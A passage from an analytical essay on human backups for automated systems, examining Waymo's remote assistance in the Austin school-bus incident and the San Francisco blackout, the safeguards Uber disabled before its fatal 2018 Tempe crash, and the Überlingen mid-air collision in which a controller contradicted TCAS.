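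The same post gave the median one-way delay between car and agent as 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures cover only the signal's travel time. The full wait also includes finding a free agent, who then has to study the scene and reply. Waymo told Markey that this takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Markey had also asked for worst-case times, which were what mattered in San Francisco, but Waymo gave none.

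Remote staff can be useful after a crash, when the car has no driver to call for help. In January 2026, a Waymo car braking from 17 miles per hour struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

All seven companies investigated by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests reveals little about its cars. That is true if most requests resolve themselves. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan, which would be much more informative. Without it, outsiders cannot estimate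 how many mistakes the assistants catch or introduce.

### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms extended from its side. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a school bus that is signaling this way. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

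NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

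The car was behaving correctly until the remote human agent answered. Under the formula, this was a false stop, even though the answer set the car moving. It put children boarding a bus at risk, and they had no say in how Waymo runs its fleet.

Waymo says the car can reject advice, but that ability did not help here, and the type of question may be why. The car can use its sensors to check whether a cyclist is about to cross a suggested path. An answer about the bus's signals is harder to check, because the software asked for help when its own reading of the scene was in doubt. The lane ahead may also have been clear. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal because a child might step out a moment later, so an empty lane is poor evidence that it is safe to go. The ability to reject advice probably protects people better from a visibly dangerous route than from a factual error.

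The question was also badly suited to a yes-or-no answer because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A mistake about either would produce the same "No". A more cautious design could keep the car waiting whenever its cameras still detected an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replied, but the car would then occasionally wait behind a bus when it didn't need to.

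Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's claim that cars ignore dangerous advice, and the evidence so far supports that argument. The office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff with foreign licences work overseas. The stop arms were out before the car sent its question and still out when it drove off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would also have shown them out. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, but nobody has shown that haste played a part.

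It is also uncertain what the car would have done without the agent. It might have waited until the bus pulled in its arms. But Waymo cars had driven past school buses before, and not because an agent gave a wrong answer. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating a case in Atlanta where a car stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off.

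In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a group of these violations to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault, and finished updating 3,067 vehicles in November. An attentive person asked about any of these cases would have told the car to stay stopped, so the recall if anything supports having someone to ask.

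Human drivers did no better on East Oltorf Street. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, and four of those passed while the Waymo car was waiting. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that month that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers and that none of the incidents had involved a collision. One morning on one street cannot confirm that Waymo's cars are safer, but it does make it hard to assume that a human driver would have waited for the bus.

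The school bus violations continued after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations had happened after the company said the fix was in place. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

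The query is meant to determine what caused the violations after the fix, so the share involving a remote agent is still unknown. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the January incident either. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. So far, one case of a remote agent giving a wrong answer is well documented, but there is no count of how often agents correctly kept a car waiting.

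### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the software sometimes sent requests for a remote human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added these requests as a precaution early in its service, when far fewer cars could send them at once.

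Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to its depots.

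Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three possible causes: the cars lost their wireless connections, they rejected everything the agents suggested, or the requests exceeded the agents' capacity. Waymo's account supports the third.

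Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more for those cars, some of which stopped more than once. Accounts of the evening often mention 1,500 stalled cars, evidently because they count each stop as a separate car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, for example, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. The 1,593 stops also include cars caught in traffic, so some had nothing to do with dark signals.

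The corrected figure is still large. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so together the cars stood still for more than 53 hours. Waymo has not published exactly how long the stops lasted or where they happened. The location matters because one stop in front of a fire engine could do more harm than a hundred on quiet side streets.

The best record of harm to other people is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing the agency prepared with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The city sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car blocked its way near 7th Street. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The patient's outcome is not in the filing.

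Firefighters ran into the same problem at a burning building near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived at 5:36, within four minutes of the call, but a Waymo car completely blocked another unit's path. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two electronic messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

A third case does not fit the explanation that agents were overloaded, because it happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it so that other units could get through.

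Immobilised cars also blocked the city's public transport in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers, who received about 40 per cent more 911 calls than on an average day, called Waymo's hotline 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one employee was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo now had too few people to answer the emergency services as well as its cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the streets.

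The city is cautious about how much of this it blames on Waymo. It counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday, but there was no blackout that Saturday. City staff keep these records to run emergency services, not to measure the effect of robotaxis, and were too busy to record many of the incidents. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The delays to the ambulance and the fire crews are stronger evidence than the totals because each can be traced to a car blocking the way at a known place and time.

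### How the queue grows

In the formula, the harm from waiting was a fixed amount per action, w, but in San Francisco it depended on how many other cars were waiting. Suppose 70 people are free to answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 250 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 110 requests a minute.

After five minutes, 550 requests are in the queue, and a car that joins it waits almost four minutes for an answer. Suppose arrivals then fall to 100 a minute, which the staff could normally handle without a backlog. The existing backlog shrinks by only 40 requests a minute, so a five-minute surge takes nearly 14 more minutes to clear. This may help explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

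The queue would not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting does not send another request. Suppose that 829 moving cars would send 250 requests a minute between them, and that the number falls in proportion as cars get stuck. The queue then levels off with about 365 cars standing still at any moment, each for a little over two and a half minutes. From the control room this might look tolerable, with every request answered in under three minutes. On the street, more than two-fifths of the cars would be obstacles. (Waymo has not published how many requests it received, so none of this estimates what actually happened.)

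Stopped robotaxis can also create more work by blocking other robotaxis, as Smith noticed some doing in San Francisco. Helping a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the one in front has moved, so the order in which remote staff take requests matters as well as the number they can handle. Smith warned that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow far longer than a staff shortage alone would.

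Seventy people may be enough on an ordinary day, when one car needs help with a badly parked lorry and another, across town, with a row of traffic cones. Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing from the usual number of requests by city and time of day. Those averages are useless in a blackout, when hundreds of cars request help at the same time and the agents must repeatedly answer the same question, whether the lights are out.

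### Fewer questions, more people or legal standards

In the invented example, any one of three changes would let the agents keep up:

| Change | Before | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| More people on duty | 70 | 125 |
| Quicker answers | 30 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Fewer requests per minute | 250 | 140 |

Nearly halving the time for each answer is the most dangerous option, though it looks the cheapest. An agent who has 17 seconds to understand an unfamiliar street is more likely to wrongly tell a car that a school bus has no active signals.

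Waymo has mainly chosen to have its cars ask for help less often. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there use that information to request fewer confirmations, so one person's decision replaces hundreds of identical ones about individual intersections. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals so that managers can act sooner.

The cars lose a second opinion at each crossing. Some of the old confirmations may have prevented accidents, for example where a car mistook a working signal for a dark one. Waymo has published no figures on this, but there was probably little harm to prevent. The company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Under the new arrangement, a wrongly marked region would mislead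 every car in it at once, so it would be sensible to remove the mark street by street as the power returns.

Hiring more agents would preserve the second opinion, but in the example it takes 55 extra people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal evening. Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, according to Claims Journal. At the February ratio, that fleet would need about 470 people on duty. The company expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. Fewer requests would help on most days, but if Waymo staffs for average demand, better software will also leave fewer people available for the next blackout. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how many agents it has for each car in operation, or when it would be able to respond faster.

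A company can also put fewer cars on the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. Running fewer cars puts the burden on the operator, which loses fares, and on customers, who wait at home for a ride, rather than on fire crews whose engines are blocked. But the company has to act early. Waymo suspended rides almost an hour after requests surged, and by then hundreds of its cars were already out in the affected streets.

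The argument for legal standards is that Waymo pays for any extra agents, while much of the harm from a long queue falls on bus passengers, ambulance patients and the city. San Francisco therefore wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies about the plans, test them in joint exercises and disclose the number, length and location of their cars' stops. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address, and pointed to the fixes it had already made.

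The city's records make that hard to accept. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The problem was dealt with only after the mayor sent a text. The city also says companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit decision, which suggests that a voluntary plan would be weakest once a company had all the permits it wanted.

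Markey's office points out that no federal rules govern remote assistance. Much of its report concerns transmission delays, overseas staff and driving licences, but regulators would learn more from the longest time a car spends waiting in a live traffic lane and from the share of planted test questions that remote agents get wrong. A limit on transmission delay would have changed nothing in San Francisco, where cars waited for minutes, and probably nothing in Austin. The report's concerns may matter in other cases, and a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can be dangerous when a person is steering remotely.

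Smith proposes changing the engineering standard that defines levels of automation. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, which means that the car can bring itself to a safe stop without anyone taking over. The standard calls this a "minimal risk condition", but Smith complains that it sets no minimum requirement for what counts as one. In Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, the class of systems that still depend on a person to take over. A minimum requirement would press companies to get a car out of the way before it waits for an answer. It would need an exception for cases like the one on East Oltorf Street, where the car was right to wait in its lane.

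## The safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car, watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. A robotaxi that needs remote help sends a question, but a test car keeps driving, so its safety driver has to spot the danger unprompted. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. Uber relied on Vasquez to brake in an emergency and had limited or switched off the automatic systems that might have braked instead.

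### The last six seconds

Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. It was 9:58 p.m., the road was dry and lit, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

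| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detected her about 350 feet ahead; the car was doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, switching several times | No response |
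| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible; a one-second braking delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
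| 0.02 | | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before then only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. Uber did train its safety drivers for this hazard, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. Uber was therefore relying on its drivers to cover a known gap in the software.

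The one-second delay was deliberate. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber allowed, the software held off braking for a second so that it could check that the hazard was real or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver during that second. If the hazard remained and the permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

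A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that full braking when the delay began might just have avoided hitting Herzberg, and that full braking a third of a second later would have roughly halved the impact speed. The car was about 73 feet from her when the delay began, and police tests found that it could stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet on that road. Uber's limits on how hard the software could brake, and how quickly the braking could build up, ruled out full braking at either point.

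Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. In the terms of the formula, the company was trying to reduce harm from false stops, which was a reasonable concern. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit them from behind, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. After the fatal crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false emergency braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

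### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. According to Uber and Volvo, their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

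These reasons differed from the reason for the delay, though early accounts tended to conflate them. In the NTSB's preliminary findings, quoted in Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, Uber explained that it did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control because this could make the car behave erratically. The final report distinguishes Uber's own restricted braking from Volvo's disabled system, and Vasquez was the fallback for both.

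Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and no response from the driver, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to prevent or soften such a collision. But Thatcham, a British research organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

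The technical conflict was also solvable. Before Uber resumed testing nine months later, it moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software drove.

### What the driver was doing

An inward-facing camera recorded where Vasquez was looking. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on an earlier lap, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

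Vasquez was not watching the road just before the crash, but accounts differ on what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers recorded problems, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee.

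The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact. The alarm sounded 0.8 seconds later, too late to help.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the driver that its software was disengaging, and she responded properly, taking control three seconds later. That alarm gave her enough time to act. In the simulation, Volvo's collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, so the same three-second response would have been slightly too late. A driver who is dependable in planned handovers can therefore still be a poor replacement for automatic brakes.

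### Why it is hard to watch a machine that works

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully because it rarely fails.

A laboratory study cited by the NTSB gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers carried out simulated flying tasks while also trying to catch any engine faults that an automated monitoring system missed. They caught 82 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed the same.

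The volunteers did well in both conditions when watching for faults was their only task. This suggests that inattention may be avoidable and that a safety driver should have no other duties. But faults in the laboratory came far more often than a pedestrian would step into the path of Uber's car, and a session lasted half an hour, much less than a working shift. A person with nothing to do for hours may find a second task, as Vasquez did.

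Choosing to stream a television show differs from losing concentration while trying to watch the road. Uber banned phone use, and Vasquez knew the rule. The vigilance research gives a company reason to expect that some drivers will stop paying attention, but it does not show that every driver would have done what she did.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. There were probably more cases, because managers rarely checked the camera footage unless someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had received a performance award in the last quarter of 2017.

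### One driver in place of two

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other sat alongside with a laptop, noting anything unusual the car did. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who made the notes on a tablet. The company told investigators that the tablet had simplified the work and that using one person per car let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise still used two people per car.

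The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence would have discouraged the driver from watching television. The NTSB found that removing them increased the driver's workload and took away a safeguard, at a time when Uber did little to check what its drivers did.

Nobody at Uber had the sole job of checking whether the remaining safeguards were enough. The testing division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager. The NTSB traced the poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers to this inadequate safety culture.

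### How a human backup can remove other safeguards

Uber's three decisions all relied on the same driver paying attention, so one lapse could undermine them all. Each looks more defensible when considered separately. Uber could delay braking because the driver would deal with real emergencies, switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because the driver could brake, and remove the second person from the car because the first was still there.

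In the formula, removing these safeguards raises p0 to p1. As a rough estimate based on Volvo's simulation, automatic braking alone would prevent about 85 collisions in 100 crossings similar to this one. A driver who looked away 34 per cent of the time, as Vasquez did, would prevent about 66, assuming the driver prevented every collision while watching and none while looking away.

| Safeguard | Collisions in 100 similar crossings |
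|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Driver only | 34 |
| Automatic brakes only | 15 |
| Both, if they fail independently | about 5 |

In this example, the driver prevents two-thirds of the collisions. But a company that removes the automatic brakes because it has a driver ends up with more than twice as many collisions as it would have with the brakes alone. The driver would have to prevent 85 per cent of collisions to make up for the loss of the automatic brakes. These numbers are illustrative. Volvo's simulation probably overstates how well its brakes work, and a driver who glances away for half a second may still react in time.

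The crash is also limited evidence of Uber's motives. The NTSB documents that the company relied on the driver in emergencies, but not that engineers would have kept Volvo's emergency braking on if the seat had been empty. They had a real technical problem to solve. Still, it is hard to imagine Uber sending an unoccupied car onto a public road with both emergency braking systems restricted or switched off. The driver's presence let Uber test the car before solving the problem.

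Arizona also required less of companies that kept a person in the test car. Under an order the governor issued on 1 March 2018, a company testing a car with nobody inside had to state in writing that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe stop if its driving system failed. A company with a person in the car did not have to submit a statement, and Uber never filed one because it always had someone aboard. Even the requirement for empty cars was weak, because the state had no process for checking what companies wrote.

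### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The others were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, where he argues that the NTSB correctly described the loss of vigilance as inevitable and then inexplicably named the person who lost it as the main cause. The objection is strong as a criticism of Uber's design, which depended on sustained attention that many people cannot give. It is weaker as a defence of Vasquez, because an employee who cannot concentrate perfectly can still put her phone away. NTSB investigations do not assign liability, so the ranking is not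 a legal verdict.

Elish (2019) uses the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* to develop the earlier idea of the moral crumple zone, in which an operator with little control takes the blame. Elish adds that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, and expects it to happen most often just after a highly publicised accident. Within days of Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

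Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents became widely known.

Vasquez fits the idea only partly. She had no control over the disabled brakes, the delay or the decision to put her in the car alone. But she could see the road and reach the brake pedal, and the NTSB found that she probably had time to prevent the crash. Elish wrote before the final report, when it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at the car's own screen. The later evidence makes her look more responsible. It also makes Uber look worse, because it shows how much the company already knew about its drivers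 and how little it checked them.

Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk (2019) gave no reasons, so the letter does not show whether Vasquez's conduct influenced the decision. Polk had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. She then returned it to that office, which pursued Vasquez.

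Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber had failed to take basic precautions and that a crash had been only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's one job had been to watch the road. The evidence is consistent with both arguments.

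### Whether the company still had a reason to be careful

A company that can leave the blame with its safety driver has less reason to pay for other safeguards. But Uber still settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, and closed its test programme in Arizona after the governor suspended it. A company can also have to pay for its driver's mistake. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) describes a $40 million award to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who died after her human-driven Uber pulled over beside a California highway. The arbitrator held Uber responsible for the driver's negligence and rejected its argument that it was only a technology platform.

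Civil liability therefore weakens the moral crumple zone as an account of who pays, but it does less to correct the account of what went wrong. A company can be liable for a driver's negligence without anyone deciding whether it should have left the automatic brakes on, and it may respond by looking for more careful drivers. It would also pay compensation only after a rare accident, whereas it would have to pay a second driver every week. Blaming Vasquez probably reduced the pressure on Uber to defend its design in court, but we can't tell from the crash whether Uber had been less careful beforehand because a driver could be blamed.

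After the crash, according to the NTSB, Uber set up a safety department, brought back the second person in its test cars and fitted cameras that sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds. Other companies faced less pressure to change. When the NTSB issued its report, 20 months after the crash, Arizona still allowed them to test as Uber had before it.

Uber still had good reason to test its car with a person in the driver's seat. The software of 2018 could not reliably recognise a woman with a bicycle, and an attentive person would probably have saved her. Elish notes that Google shifted its self-driving programme away from cars that hand over to a person in difficult situations, because it could not reasonably solve the handover problem. But a company still has to find out whether its software is ready to drive alone, and a person who can brake is valuable while it does.

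Pennsylvania tried to make safety drivers more dependable through guidance influenced by Uber's crash. It asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two people or give a single driver enhanced training. When Uber resumed testing on the state's roads in December 2018, a simulation indicated that its newer software would have identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Even so, Uber put two people in each car, limited each driver to four hours at the wheel per shift and left Volvo's automatic brakes on.

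## The Überlingen collision: a controller against an automatic warning

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Thirty-six seconds earlier, an automatic system had given both crews instructions that could have prevented the collision. One crew followed its instruction, but the other followed an air traffic controller, who had told it to do the opposite.

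### How two aircraft agree on a way out

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. If they fail, the last defence is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of the controller. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS uses these replies to work out where each aircraft is heading and recalculates the time until the closest approach every second.

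*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, describes two stages of warning. At cruising height, the first comes up to 48 seconds before the closest approach. A recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft. The second comes at 35 seconds or less and tells the crew how to avoid a collision, usually by climbing or descending. The two TCAS computers coordinate so that if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". TCAS assumes that the pilots will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

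In 2002 TCAS could not move the controls, so each pilot was a human in the loop in the strict sense. But each was responsible for only half of the plan, and the rest depended on a stranger in the other cockpit.

### One controller, two screens and no telephone

The control centre in Zurich managed the airspace over Überlingen, with two controllers on the night shift. At about 11:15 p.m. one of them went to rest in a lounge, out of earshot. This was against the official roster, but managers had tolerated it for years. The controller who stayed had to cover two workstations with separate radio frequencies, rolling his chair from one to the other.

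Technicians were also changing the centre's computers that night. Their work disabled the visual alert that would have warned the controller of a conflict, and cut off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The written instructions for the work did not explain these effects. When a delayed Airbus needed to land at Friedrichshafen, he tried seven times to phone the airport on a faulty backup system.

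Meanwhile, two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. One was a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots. The other was a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The aircraft were still 64 nautical miles apart when the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich, but the controller did not notice the conflict.

Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger when their own alert went off about two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to phone Zurich. Their rules did not let them radio the aircraft without first coordinating with the Zurich controller, whom they could not reach. An alarm also sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before impact, but nobody there heard it.

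### The last fifty seconds

The controller needed to act by 11:33:49 p.m. to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. He gave his first instruction exactly a minute later, 43 seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
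| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot starts down about two seconds later | Finishes speaking |
| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 19 | Captain asks where the other aircraft is | | Says it is to the right, when it is to the left |
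| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot points this out | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller repeated his instruction because the Tupolev's crew had not acknowledged it. According to BFU, this was because they were disagreeing about TCAS. His second call ended that discussion. The copilot who had pointed out the TCAS instruction was sitting behind the pilots and had no official duties on the flight, while the captain who preferred the controller's instruction was the airline's chief pilot.

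Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before impact. TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so a controller could unknowingly contradict one unless a crew had reported it by radio.

### Two workable plans

The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but by itself it would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions accurately.

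Rough estimates from the recorded descent and the standard TCAS climb rate show how the outcome depended on the combination of choices:

| | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructed | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructed | Safe separation | About 700 feet apart |
| Tupolev stays level | About 700 feet apart | Probable collision |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | Collision | About 1,100 feet apart |

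Even ignoring both instructions would have been safer for the Tupolev's crew than following the controller. Descending was deadly only because the Boeing's pilots were also descending, as their part of the automatic system's plan required.

In the formula, the harm from a false stop, C, is a fixed number. In this collision, C depended on whether somebody else was relying on the action that the human reversed. The Tupolev's crew could not consult the Boeing's pilots, who followed their training and died because of a decision in the other cockpit. A person who overrides one of several coordinated machines needs to know what the others will do next, and neither the controller nor the Tupolev's captain knew this.

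### Contradictory rules

The Tupolev captain's manual gave conflicting guidance, so whether he broke the rules depends on which passage is applied. One passage called the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout the most important means of avoiding collisions, and described TCAS as an additional aid. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction.

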